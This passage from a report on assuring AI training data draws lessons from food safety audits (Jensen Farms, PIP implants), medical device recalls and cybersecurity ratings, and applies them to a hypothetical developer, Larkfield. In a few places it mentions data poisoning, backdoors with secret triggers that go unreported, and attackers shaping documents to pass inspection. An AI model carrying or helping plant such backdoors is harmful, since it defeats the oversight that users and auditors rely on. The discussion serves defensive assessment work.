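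For the Apollo flights, the team adapted a method military engineers used to find how equipment could fail. The team looked for each point in production where a hazard could enter, worked out how to control it there, and measured the controls frequently. This method became hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP. US regulators first required it for some canned foods in 1973, and after an outbreak of *E. coli* in 1993 they extended it to meat, poultry, seafood and juice.

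The current international version is in Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022), part of a collection of food standards that many governments follow. It has seven steps, each shown here with an example from a juice plant and a possible equivalent at Larkfield.

| Step | Juice plant | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze the hazards | Harmful bacteria on the fruit | Virology papers in web text |
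| Find the critical control points | The pasteurizer | The filter |
| Set validated critical limits | A temperature and time shown to kill enough bacteria | A threshold shown to catch enough virology papers |
| Monitor the controls | Record the temperature of every batch | Record the threshold and coverage of every run |
| Plan corrective actions | Hold back underheated juice and heat it again | Hold back unfiltered documents and filter them |
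| Validate the plan and verify that it works | Check the thermometer, test samples of juice | Add known virology papers and count how many get through |
| Keep records | Temperature logs and test results | Filtering logs and test results |

Codex Alimentarius distinguishes between validation, monitoring and verification. Validation is obtaining evidence that a control, when properly applied, can reduce the hazard to a specified level. Monitoring is observing or measuring the control while it operates. Verification is using further checks, such as product tests, to determine whether the control is working as intended. The juice plant's temperature log is a monitoring record, so an auditor cannot tell from it whether the temperature limit is high enough to kill the bacteria.

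Complete HACCP requires validation, so it provides the strongest grade of process evidence, a demonstration that the procedure works. Checking a HACCP plan only on paper does not provide that demonstration. Food Safety Magazine notes that a 2020 revision added validation to the wording of the Codex principles, which made the requirement harder to overlook.

The first step is a weak point because a plant will not design a control for a hazard it has not listed. The US government's review of meat and poultry plants found that incomplete hazard analysis was the main fault. *Beyond the Score* (Muse), a column by a food safety auditor, gives examples that include deli meat factories whose monitoring programs did not mention *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that can contaminate such meat and kill people who eat it.

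### Jensen Farms

In 2011 cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused an outbreak of *Listeria* infection. The final count was 147 people ill and 33 dead, according to the Associated Press's *33 Listeria Deaths Is Final Tally Tied To Jensen Farms*. On 25 July, days before the first reported illness, a private auditor had scored the farm's packing house 96% and rated it "superior".

*The Deadly 2011 Cantaloupe Listeria Outbreak*, by Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of foodborne illness, gives the most detailed account of the audit. The visit lasted just over four hours, and the farm knew the date in advance. The auditor recorded three major deficiencies: wooden packing tables, doors left open, and no hot water for washing hands. The auditor also noted that the farm washed its melons in water with no antimicrobial, but deducted no points for this. The auditor recorded "total compliance"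 on whether the design and condition of the equipment allowed effective cleaning.

FDA investigators reached the opposite conclusion about the equipment in September. The FDA's *Environmental Assessment* (2011) describes washing and drying machinery, bought second-hand that July, that still had dirt and bits of produce on it after the farm took it apart and cleaned it. Water pooled on the floor beneath the packing line. The farm also put melons into cold storage without cooling them first, which probably caused condensation and helped the bacteria grow.

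Of 39 swabs from the packing house, 13 contained *Listeria* that matched strains from patients. According to Marler, 12 of the 13 came from the processing line, and five of ten melons from cold storage were also contaminated. At the rate of 13 in 39, an auditor who took five swabs at random would have had about an 87% chance of finding the bacterium. However, the investigators took their swabs almost seven weeks after the audit on 25 July, and nobody knows how far the contamination had spread at the time of the audit.

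Private auditors could not normally take swabs. Food safety consultant Roy Costa explains in Food Safety News' *Process and Substance in Third-Party Food Safety Audits* that they have to rely on the company's own test results. The standard used at Jensen Farms, as the auditing firm interpreted it, made equipment testing optional. Marler reports that the farm did no routine microbial testing, so the auditor had no results to review.

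The scoring system also allowed high marks despite serious faults. The farm lost 10 points for lacking hot water. Costa describes audits worth more than 1,000 points in which auditors would also deduct 10 points for failing to validate the cleanliness of recirculated wash water. The pass mark for the Jensen audit was 80%. At that mark, a packing house in a 1,000-point audit could lose 10 points on each of 20 questions and still pass, provided none of them triggered an automatic failure.

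Primus Labs, the main auditing company, gave passing grades in 98.7% of its audits in 2010, according to Food Safety News' *Congressional Probe Finds Many to Blame for Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak*. Only 1.3% failed, so if 5% of the sites had a dangerous fault, the audits failed at most about a quarter of those sites. Such an audit may still help a plant fix small problems, but a buyer can learn very little from a pass.

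### The auditors' defense

The auditors replied that they had done the audit they were hired to do. CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) reports that the president of Primus told congressional investigators its audits compare a client with the industry's baseline standards and do not push it toward best practice. The head of the subcontractor that carried out the audit said clients lost points for breaking FDA regulations but not for ignoring FDA guidance. The FDA had no specific regulations on processing cantaloupes, only draft guidance from 2009.

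This defense is reasonable on some points. Costa writes that neither the audit standard nor the FDA's guidance specifically required a sanitizer in wash water that the farm used only once, and that research does not show that chlorine removes much *Listeria* that has attached to a fruit. The FDA also described the outbreak as the first *Listeria* outbreak it had documented from whole cantaloupes, so the standard's writers may not have had *Listeria* in mind.

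It is much weaker on the equipment. The audit already included a question about whether the machinery was easy to clean, and the answer was wrong, judging by the FDA's later assessment. Better standards would not have corrected that error, but swabbing the machinery might have.

The previous year's audit, which gave the farm a score of 95%, may have contributed to the outbreak. When the owners asked how to make the operation safer, the auditor suggested replacing a cooler that recirculated chlorinated water. They bought equipment designed for potatoes and stopped adding chlorine. The FDA told the congressional investigators that these two changes were probable causes of the contamination. An auditor's recommendation can introduce a new hazard, so the plant needs to validate the changed process before relying on it.

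### Positive tests that companies disregarded

Test results don't help if a company conceals or ignores them. In January 2009 the Peanut Corporation of America began recalling peanut products contaminated with *Salmonella*. The outbreak sickened 691 people and killed nine, and the recall eventually covered more than 3,900 products. *Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013) describes what the auditors and the company knew beforehand.

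In March 2008 an auditor rated the company's plant in Georgia "superior". The auditor specialized in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts could carry *Salmonella*. State inspectors found only minor problems. But the company's records contained positive *Salmonella* tests going back to June 2007. Federal investigators found these results only after the outbreak. Costa writes that the company had knowingly distributed contaminated products.

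Here the test evidence was right and the audit was wrong, but the tests protected nobody because the company controlled the results. An AI developer that tests its own model could likewise give an assessor only the clean results. The assessor would need to know how many tests the developer had run.

A company can also fail to recognize what its tests mean. In 2008 deli meat from Maple Leaf Foods in Canada caused 57 illnesses and 22 deaths. Powell and colleagues report that the plant kept all the required records, trained its staff and received satisfactory marks from federal inspectors. It tested its products every month and never found *Listeria*. It also took more than 3,000 samples a year from the factory environment, and several tested positive for *Listeria* species in the months before the outbreak became public.

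The most probable source was meat residue deep inside the slicing machines, which staff had cleaned according to the manufacturer's instructions. Product tests gave false reassurance. The environmental tests gave a warning that needed interpretation, but the company treated the positive samples as separate incidents and missed the pattern. It had no duty to report them. Both kinds of evidence failed, because the cleaning procedure did not work and the company did not act on the tests that could have revealed this.

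### The case against audits, and what it leaves out

Powell and colleagues argue that an audit covers a small fraction of a plant's production time and that its quality depends on the standard, the checklist and the auditor's skill. Its scope can also be too narrow. In 2007 the snack Veggie Booty caused a *Salmonella* outbreak although its factory had an "excellent" rating. The audits had not covered the ingredient suppliers. Buyers often require audits that the supplier pays for, and they may not read the reports closely. Powell said in Food Engineering's *The problem with audits* (2012) that many buyers believe an audit fully verifies every product and process.

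They would keep audits, and they recommend unannounced visits, microbial tests, coverage of ingredient suppliers, and inspections by the buyers themselves. Buyers' own auditors had identified problems at the Peanut Corporation of America that the independent auditor missed.

Recent outbreaks have revived criticism of food safety audits. Most large food companies now hold certificates under standards recognized by the Global Food Safety Initiative, an industry body founded in 2000 to make private audits more consistent. In July 2024, Boar's Head recalled liverwurst and other deli meats during a *Listeria* outbreak. *Regulatory responses to foodborne illness outbreaks in the United States* examines that outbreak as one of its two cases. In October, BrucePac recalled ready-to-eat meat and poultry because of possible *Listeria* contamination. Muse lists both companies among those that had passed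 private and government audits, in most cases with acceptable or even excellent scores, and concludes that the whole system is broken.

The cases don't fully support that conclusion. If 98% of plants pass their audits, most outbreaks will come from plants that passed, even if a pass indicates somewhat better safety. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that almost any business involved in an outbreak is likely to have had an audit.

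They knew of no study that had compared private audit scores with later outbreaks, and nobody had evaluated the Global Food Safety Initiative. The closest evidence they cite is a ten-year study of American railroads, in which high audit scores were associated with somewhat better legal compliance but not necessarily with better safety. Muse's argument in 2025 still relied on a list of failures. The best comparisons in food safety involve government inspections of restaurants.

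### Do inspection scores predict outbreaks?

Restaurant inspectors observe conditions directly instead of reading paperwork, so their scores combine process evidence with some inspection of the product and its surroundings. Researchers have compared these scores with later outbreaks in several places.

| Place | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle area, 1986–87 | 28 restaurants with outbreaks, 56 without | Average scores of 83.8 and 90.9 |
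| Tennessee, 1999–2002 | 49 restaurants with outbreaks, all inspections in the state | Average scores of 81.2 and 82.2 |
| Finland, 2015–18 | Restaurants and institutional caterers with and without outbreaks | Little difference for restaurants, worse earlier results for caterers with outbreaks |

*Results of routine restaurant inspections can predict outbreaks of foodborne illness* (Irwin, Ballard and colleagues, 1989) matched each Seattle restaurant that had an outbreak with two others in the same health district inspected at about the same time. Restaurants with poor inspection scores were five times as likely to have an outbreak, and those that had broken the rules on keeping hazardous foods at a safe temperature were ten times as likely. Both figures are rough because there were only 28 outbreaks, but temperature violations apparently predicted outbreaks better than the total score did.

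*Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) covered far more inspections, 167,574, but found no significant difference between the outbreak restaurants' last scores and the state average. Individual inspectors' average scores ranged from 69 to 92, a spread of 23 points, which is more than three times the gap that Irwin and colleagues found between restaurants with and without outbreaks. A good restaurant with a strict inspector could easily score lower than a bad one with a lenient inspector, which would hide a real relationship between scores and outbreaks. Matching by district may have removed some of this variation in Seattle.

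The Tennessee form also gave weight to things that rarely make people ill. Thirteen of its 44 items were critical for food safety, but the 12 violations that inspectors cited most often were all noncritical, such as dirty floors and walls. Inspectors found at least one critical violation in 44% of inspections that scored above 80. The two most common critical violations, poor hygiene and improper storage of toxic items, were more frequent before outbreaks, but Jones and colleagues caution that there were too few outbreaks to conclude much from this.

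Findings elsewhere are also mixed. *Recurrent critical violations of the food code in retail food service establishments* (2020) cites a Los Angeles County study that found a significant relationship, while Powell and colleagues cite a Miami-Dade County study that did not.

The Finnish study suggests that the link between inspection results and outbreaks depends on the kind of kitchen. According to Food Safety News' *Study assesses link between inspection results and outbreaks* (2022), institutional caterers with outbreaks had done worse than those without on the cleanliness and upkeep of their premises and equipment. Restaurants with outbreaks had done better than those without on hand hygiene and work clothes. The typical gap between the inspection and the outbreak was more than seven months, long enough for a kitchen to correct its faults or develop new ones.

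Even the strong relationship in Seattle would poorly predict which restaurant will have the next outbreak, because outbreaks are rare. Tennessee had about 13,000 restaurants, so 49 outbreak restaurants in four years is roughly one in 1,000 a year. Suppose that a fifth of restaurants score poorly and are five times as likely as the rest to have an outbreak. About 0.3% of the poor scorers would have one in a given year, compared with 0.06% of the others. A health department could sensibly visit the poor scorers more often. Closing them all would shut more than 300 restaurants for each outbreak prevented, and over 40% of outbreaks would still occur elsewhere.

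These figures understate the number of failures, because many outbreaks go unreported and investigators cannot always trace an illness to the restaurant that caused it. Some restaurants in the comparison group may therefore have made people ill. Missed outbreaks usually make inspections look less informative than they are, unless health departments search harder for outbreaks at restaurants they already distrust.

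### Illness after the rules changed

A rule may make food safer even if nobody can use its results to predict the next failure. Coglianese and Crum point to research on foodborne illness as evidence that management-based rules reduce harm, but national trends since HACCP became mandatory are hard to interpret. An FDA adviser told NASA that companies had become better at preventing outbreaks while health agencies had become better at detecting them. Known *Salmonella* outbreaks in the United States generally rose from the early or mid-1990s to the early 2000s, but the number of confirmed cases in those outbreaks fell.

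The fall in cases is consistent with HACCP working, but also with investigators detecting outbreaks earlier and stopping them before many people fell ill. It did not lead to a lasting drop in infections overall. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, write that the national rate of *Salmonella* infection had not changed in 20 years. The rate might have risen without HACCP, but there was no similar country or group of plants without the rules to compare against.

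Firestone and Hedberg did have a comparison group for a different policy, New York City's 2010 requirement that restaurants post their inspection results as letter grades. Over the next five years, the city's rate of *Salmonella* infection fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state, compared with the five years before. At that pace, the relative fall over five years would be about 24%.

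The policy was not assigned at random, so something else in the city may have changed at the same time, but this is still better evidence of an effect than the national trend. It also shows why a grade can be useful without being a good predictor, since restaurants may clean up to avoid posting a bad one. *Better Use of Restaurant Inspection Data Could Help Prevent Foodborne Illness Outbreaks* (Henderson, 2026) reports a review of such research that found inspection scores in New York had also improved. The public grades for training data summaries might similarly encourage better disclosure.

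The same review credits inspections with helping to reduce outbreaks from bacteria that produce toxins in food, by targeting two direct causes, unsafe temperatures and poor personal hygiene. Together with the temperature result from Seattle, this suggests that checks work best when they cover the few conditions that cause the harm, and that adding many loosely related items to the score can obscure the result.

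### Applying food safety methods to training data

NASA's original argument against product testing is weaker for AI, because testing a model does not use it up and every copy of a version has the same weights. Testers can run a million prompts on one copy and apply the results to the others. The better reasons to examine how Larkfield made its model are that some failures are too rare for tests to find and some appear only with a secret trigger.

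Several practical lessons do carry over. The FDA found *Listeria* in the packing house but not in the fields, and concluded that the contamination had probably occurred during packing. Larkfield could sample its documents when they arrive, after filtering and after mixing, to find out where dangerous material enters or gets through. An audit of Larkfield should also cover the companies that supply its licensed archives and synthetic data, which the Veggie Booty audits would have left out. The auditor's report should give the filter's measured catch rate separately, because in a total score good paperwork could make up for a poor filter.

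Several auditors should also assess the same developer independently before anyone relies on their scores. If their scores varied as much as those of Tennessee's restaurant inspectors, a difference between two developers' scores might mostly reflect which auditor assessed each one.

The analogy is weakest for hazards that nobody can yet recognize. *Listeria* is a known organism with an accepted laboratory test, and investigators can match a strain from a machine to a strain from a patient. Fingerprint lists give Larkfield something similar for known abuse images, and it can at least measure a filter for virology papers against labeled examples. But a poisoned document may look like an ordinary list of numbers, and there is no agreed test for it. Unlike bacteria, an attacker can also study the inspection and choose a document that will pass.

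Food producers also have the advantage of heat, which kills many kinds of bacteria even if no one has tested for them, whereas a data filter removes only what it detects. The nearest equivalent to heat for training data is differential privacy, which limits leakage without requiring anyone to identify the sensitive documents. However, it offers much less protection against poisoning by hundreds of documents.

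## Medical devices: inspections, clinical testing and recalls

Medical device regulators use both process and behavioral evidence. They inspect factories, which gives them mostly process evidence, and they require manufacturers to test some devices on patients, which is the nearest equivalent to testing a trained model. They also record recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects a device or withdraws it from use. Researchers can therefore check how well inspections and clinical tests predicted later recalls.

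### How a device reaches the market

The FDA sorts medical devices sold in the United States into three classes by risk. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives tongue depressors as an example of the lowest class, powered wheelchairs of the middle one and pacemakers of the highest. Devices in the highest class need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must run a clinical trial and provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

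Most devices in the middle class take a quicker route called 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law. The manufacturer has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and can often do so with laboratory tests and a written comparison. From 2008 to 2017, the FDA cleared 28,246 devices by this route and gave premarket approval to 310.

The older device may have reached the market the same way, so a long chain of clearances can rest on very little evidence. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced such chains and found 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two predated the clearance system, and the FDA's database had no summary for six others. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests without giving results, and contained no clinical data. Larkfield could similarly argue that its new dataset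 closely resembles the last one, which caused no known harm, but that argument would be worth little unless somebody had examined the last one.

The FDA also inspects factories to check the quality system, meaning the procedures for designing, making and checking a product. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) reproduces some redacted findings. One plant had not adequately validated a test method it used to accept assembled parts. Another had changed its rules for suppliers that refuse audits, but skipped the review its own procedures required. One regulation the inspectors cited requires a manufacturer to validate any process whose results it cannot fully verify by later inspection and testing. A similar rule would suit data filtering, because nobody can test a finished model for every document the filter missed.

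### Factory inspections and later recalls

Ball and colleagues linked 4,767 FDA inspections from 2000 to 2006 with 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants. An inspection can end with no action, with voluntary action, where the FDA leaves the plant to correct its faults, or with official action, where the FDA steps in. To find out whether these outcomes predicted recalls, the researchers used a Cox proportional hazards model, which has the form

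h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is a plant's recall hazard, the rate at which recalls occur at time t, and h₀(t) is a baseline shared by all plants. Each x is a feature of the plant or the inspection, such as the outcome, the number of products or the number of recent recalls, and each b measures how strongly that feature raises or lowers the hazard. The study used a version of the model that allows a plant to have more than one recall.

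Inspection outcomes predicted recalls. In one version of the model, the coefficient for an inspection that ended with no action, relative to one that led to official action, was −0.41. This gives a hazard ratio of exp(−0.41) = 0.66, so a plant with a clean inspection had a recall hazard about a third lower than an otherwise similar plant facing official action. If 10% of the plants facing official action had a recall within a year, about 7% of those with clean inspections would too. The link is statistically reliable but only moderately strong, and a hospital choosing a supplier could not rely on a clean inspection alone.

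The link weakened when the same investigator returned to a plant. At the estimated rate, two or three return visits would eliminate the difference between a clean outcome and a bad one. Whatever outcome the investigator reported, the recall hazard was also higher after repeat visits than after the first, by 21% after the second visit and 57% after the third.

Siemsen's explanation, in INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), is that managers and investigators get to know each other, which lets the plant relax its standards. Ball and colleagues found that neither a plant's previous inspection outcome nor its recent recalls predicted how often the same investigator returned, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the FDA sends investigators back to plants already in trouble.

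They also separated an investigator's consecutive visits to a plant from return visits made after a colleague had inspected it. The recall hazard rose with consecutive visits but was lower with return visits. This supports Siemsen's explanation, because if the cause were a troubled plant, the hazard should be high in both cases.

The estimates for later visits are rough because the data include only 171 third visits, compared with 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits. An inspection can also affect the recall it is supposed to predict. An investigator who finds a serious fault may prompt the manufacturer to recall products it has already sold, which would make the inspection look more predictive. If the plant instead corrects the fault in time to avoid a recall, the inspection will look less predictive even though it was effective.

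Earlier research on familiar inspectors counted the violations they found, but a lower count could mean either that the plant had improved or that the inspector had become complacent. In Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, Ball argues that recalls are a more objective measure because they are hard to manipulate. They are harder to manipulate than an inspector's findings, but manufacturers usually begin recalls voluntarily, as *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* explains, so a conscientious firm may recall a product that a careless firm would leave on sale.

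According to INFORMS, the researchers estimated that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, 20% of the total, and cost the FDA $800,000 in extra travel, or about $8,000 per recall prevented. The estimate assumes that familiarity causes the extra recalls, but at this price rotation would probably be worthwhile even if the true effect were much smaller. Larkfield's customers could reasonably ask for a new auditor at each visit, or at least that no auditor come twice in a row.

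### PIP's breast implants

In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies certify many devices, and the manufacturer chooses which one to use. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which made silicone breast implants, chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed its approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined PIP's design file, which named a gel from the supplier Nusil. TÜV certified the design in March 2004.

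PIP had been using an unapproved gel in its implants since October 2002, according to the criminal investigation described in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. The health ministry recommended that women have the implants removed because the gel could cause inflammation and the implants could rupture early. TÜV had checked PIP's premises 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper.

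EU law required TÜV to audit the quality system, inspect the factory, examine the design file and make regular surveillance visits. It also allowed TÜV to visit unannounced and have products tested. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) held that notified bodies such as TÜV had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records. But it held that a notified body must be alert and take all necessary steps once there is evidence that a device may not comply. The German court that referred the case had found that TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced.

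TÜV Rheinland had plenty of process evidence about PIP's breast implants. It states in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that it never tested the implants, and that PIP gave TÜV's auditors complete documentation on the approved gel, including batch records, while hiding all signs of the unapproved gel. A laboratory could presumably have found the difference by comparing the gel in a finished implant with the approved gel.

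The false records also contained evidence of the fraud. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its purchasing database, but it did not falsify the entries for Nusil gel. Recorded purchases of Nusil gel fell sharply from 2002 and stopped in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. The German court had found that TÜV never inspected business records, but the French courts found that its auditors had checked the purchasing department between 2004 and 2009.

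The Cour de cassation accepted that this mismatch was an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because employees hid the unapproved gel only when they learned an audit was coming. TÜV could also have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

TÜV had objected that matching purchases to production is complicated. An auditor would have to pick out one gel among many raw materials, count only the relevant implants, and allow for stock and canceled orders. These difficulties are a good reason for missing a small discrepancy, but a much weaker one for missing a whole year without purchases.

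Courts have disagreed about TÜV's liability. In 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence upheld claims by 13,456 women (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). Two years later the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duty of vigilance, but sent damages back to a lower court. The appeals court had blamed TÜV for certified implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began. German courts have ruled in TÜV's favor in more than 240 decisions, and TÜV reports that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims. French courts issued further rulings in 2024. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, report that a certifier can be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect.

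An assessor at Larkfield could make the kind of comparison that would have exposed PIP. If the suppliers' records show that they delivered 2 million articles, but Larkfield's training log lists 20 million licensed articles, most of the articles in the log came from somewhere else. The comparison works because Larkfield doesn't control the suppliers' records. It would not reveal a poisoned article among the 2 million.

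### Clinical testing and recalls

Dubin and colleagues found that devices with premarket approval were recalled more often than those with 510(k) clearance, even though premarket approval involves clinical trials. By the end of 2019, manufacturers had recalled 27.1% of the approved devices and 10.7% of the cleared ones. Allowing for time on the market, the recall hazard was 2.7 times as high for the approved devices, and 7.3 times as high for recalls in the most serious category.

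The trials are unlikely to have caused these faults. The FDA requires trials for the riskiest devices, and it more often requires further studies and monitoring after approving them. Comparing tested and untested products can therefore make testing look harmful if the tested ones were riskier to begin with. The same could happen with AI models if developers test their most capable ones most thoroughly.

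Several earlier studies had concluded that 510(k) devices were more dangerous, often because they looked only at recalled devices. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* describes one study in which 510(k) devices accounted for 71% of 113 high-risk recalls. That share does not show that they were more dangerous, because about 99% of the devices in Dubin and colleagues' data had come to market through the 510(k) route.

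AI devices allow a fairer comparison because nearly all took the same regulatory route. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj et al., 2025) examined the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024, most of them for radiology. The FDA had cleared 97.1% through the 510(k) route. Public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that there had been none for 218, and were unclear for the other 180.

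Of these 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, meaning they used existing patient data, and only 53 were prospective, including 12 randomized trials. The documents did not give the design of the other 259. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives a more recent count in its title.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) linked 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of them. The odds of recall were 2.8 times higher for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This estimate adjusts for medical specialty, company type and whether the FDA cleared the device before or after the start of 2020.

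The odds were also 5.9 times higher for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products quickly. Large companies may also sell more units, which would give users more chances to notice a fault.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used Windecker and colleagues' data. The raw numbers look much like Lee and colleagues' result.

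| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None conducted | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The odds of recall were 3.2 times higher for devices with no study than for those with one, but most of the difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. They then found no clear association between recall and having no study. For devices whose documents did not mention a study, the hazard ratio was 1.39 (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52). Under their model, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in this range, which includes 1, or no effect.

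Ren and colleagues still described missing information as associated with recall, because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the model predicts a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if there was a study, 4.9% if there was none and 5.4% if the documents lacked this information. The intervals around these predictions overlap almost completely.

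Differences in method may explain why Lee and colleagues found a stronger association. Ren and colleagues accounted for whether a device included hardware, but Lee and colleagues did not. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined hardware and software, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. If devices with hardware are also less likely to have a reported study, part of Lee and colleagues' odds ratio reflects the hardware. Lee and colleagues also put devices from 2020 and 2024 in the same group, although the older ones had had far longer to be recalled. Ren and colleagues modeled the time to recall.

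On the other hand, Ren and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of poor testing. Their model included more than 30 variables but only 43 recalled devices, so they used a method that shrinks weak effects toward zero. They also adjusted for problems reported after release. If poor testing leads to problems in use, and those problems lead to recalls, this adjustment hides part of the harm from poor testing. It is like comparing the death rates of smokers and nonsmokers after adjusting for lung cancer.

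The two studies make it plausible that clinically tested AI devices fail less often, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. As with certificates, part of any difference may arise because careful manufacturers run more studies. Devices whose documents did not mention a study had nearly the same recall rate as devices known to have none, which may be the most useful detail for an assessor. If a developer's training data summary does not mention a test, an assessor can reasonably assume for now that there was none.

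### Surveillance after release

A third source of evidence is postmarket surveillance, the collection of reports about problems with products already in use. In the United States, manufacturers, health workers and others report problems to an FDA database called MAUDE. In Europe, manufacturers issue field safety notices when they take corrective action. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the notices published by regulators in 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 2.7% of the devices that appeared in neither source, 16.7% of those only in MAUDE, 28.0% of those only in the European notices and 50.0% of those in both.

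Their counts can be used to calculate a catch rate and a false alarm rate for each device feature, treated as a warning of recall. These rates are not adjusted for other features.

| Warning sign | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clinical study reported | 70% | 43% | 1.6 |
| Device includes hardware | 67% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Problem report or safety notice | 49% | 7% | 7.5 |

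A report from the field was by far the most informative sign, but about half of the recalled devices had no such report. The comparison also favors surveillance, because Ren and colleagues counted every report published by the end of August 2024. Some may have appeared after the recall, and a safety notice may announce the same correction as the recall. After adjustment, the hazard ratio for devices with only European notices was 4.28, but its credible interval ran from 1.01 to 13.10.

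Surveillance also takes time, and people use the faulty product in the meantime. Half of the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' data had been on the market for more than 458 days. Surveillance of PIP's implants showed little sign of a problem for years. TÜV told the French courts that, according to a report by French health authorities, the implants' rupture rate stayed close to the average for other manufacturers from 2002 to 2007 and rose only at the end of 2009. By then PIP had been using the unapproved gel for seven years.

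Of the three sources, factory inspection has the best-documented link to later recalls, at least when the investigator is new to the plant. Clinical testing has the least certain link, but only it can show before release whether a device works on patients. Surveillance may be the most informative about a particular device, but only after patients have been exposed to it.

For AI models, surveillance is most useful when users can recognize a fault. A user who finds a stranger's phone number in an answer can report it, and Larkfield could trace the report to a dataset if it had recorded which data went into each version of the model. But the stranger may never find out. Attackers who use a model to plan a crime, or who know the trigger for a backdoor, have strong reasons not to report the fault.

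Lee and colleagues suggest that regulators could issue time-limited clearances for AI devices, which would lapse unless the manufacturer supplied confirmatory data. A certificate for training data could likewise expire after a year unless the developer submitted incident reports and new test results. This would be a sensible way to catch faults that appear in ordinary use, but it would do little about a dormant backdoor, because a model with one is almost as likely to go a year without complaints as a model without one.

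## Cybersecurity: certificates, outside measurements and breaches

Surveillance of medical devices depends on somebody noticing a fault and reporting it. In cybersecurity, outsiders can look for signs of trouble themselves, because part of almost every organization's network faces the public internet. Breaches also leave public records, although many victims never report them. However, attackers can read the security standard and plan around it, a complication that food safety and medical devices mostly lack.

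### Forms of assurance

An organization that wants to reassure customers about its security can offer several kinds of evidence.

| Form | What happens | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The organization answers a questionnaire, and an assessor may review the answers | Process |
| Management-system certificate, such as ISO 27001 | An auditor checks how the organization identifies and manages its risks | Process |
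| SOC 2 report, Type 1 | An accountant examines the design of the controls on one date | Process |
| SOC 2 report, Type 2 | An accountant tests whether the controls operated over a period | Process |
| Technical testing | A tester scans the systems or tries to break in | Behavioral |

ISO 27001 is the information security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. According to a flyer from BSI (2024), the British standards body, a certificate typically lasts three years, with annual audits, and the safeguards a company applies depend on its type of business. Two certified companies may therefore have quite different defenses.

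SOC 2 is a security audit standard for service companies such as cloud software providers. If Larkfield's filter were one of the audited controls, customers could learn from a Type 1 report that a suitable filter existed on 1 March, and from a Type 2 report that staff had run it properly from March to September. Evidence that staff ran the filter properly is the middle grade of process evidence. Neither report would normally include the filter's catch rate.

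Technical testing can be done with or without the organization's cooperation. A penetration tester has permission to attack the organization's systems. Other outsiders measure only what anyone on the internet can see, and some companies sell ratings based on these measurements.

### Forecasting breaches from outside

*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) tested how well outside measurements forecast security incidents. The researchers collected more than 1,000 incident reports from August 2013 to December 2014 from three public databases. The reports covered incidents such as defaced websites, hijacked accounts and attacks on web applications. They excluded physical theft and deliberate misuse by staff.

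For each organization, they measured 258 features of its network. Five were signs of mismanagement, such as mail servers that anyone could use to send spam, or website certificates that browsers did not trust. Another 180 were daily counts, over 60 days, of the organization's addresses on blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning other networks for weaknesses. They calculated 72 summary features from these counts, including how long bad periods lasted and how often they returned. The last feature was the size of the network.

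They then trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees into one risk score between 0 and 1. They used roughly the earlier half of the incidents for training and the later half to test its forecasts, along with randomly chosen networks that had no reported incident. The forecasts were about as good up to a year ahead as they were a month ahead.

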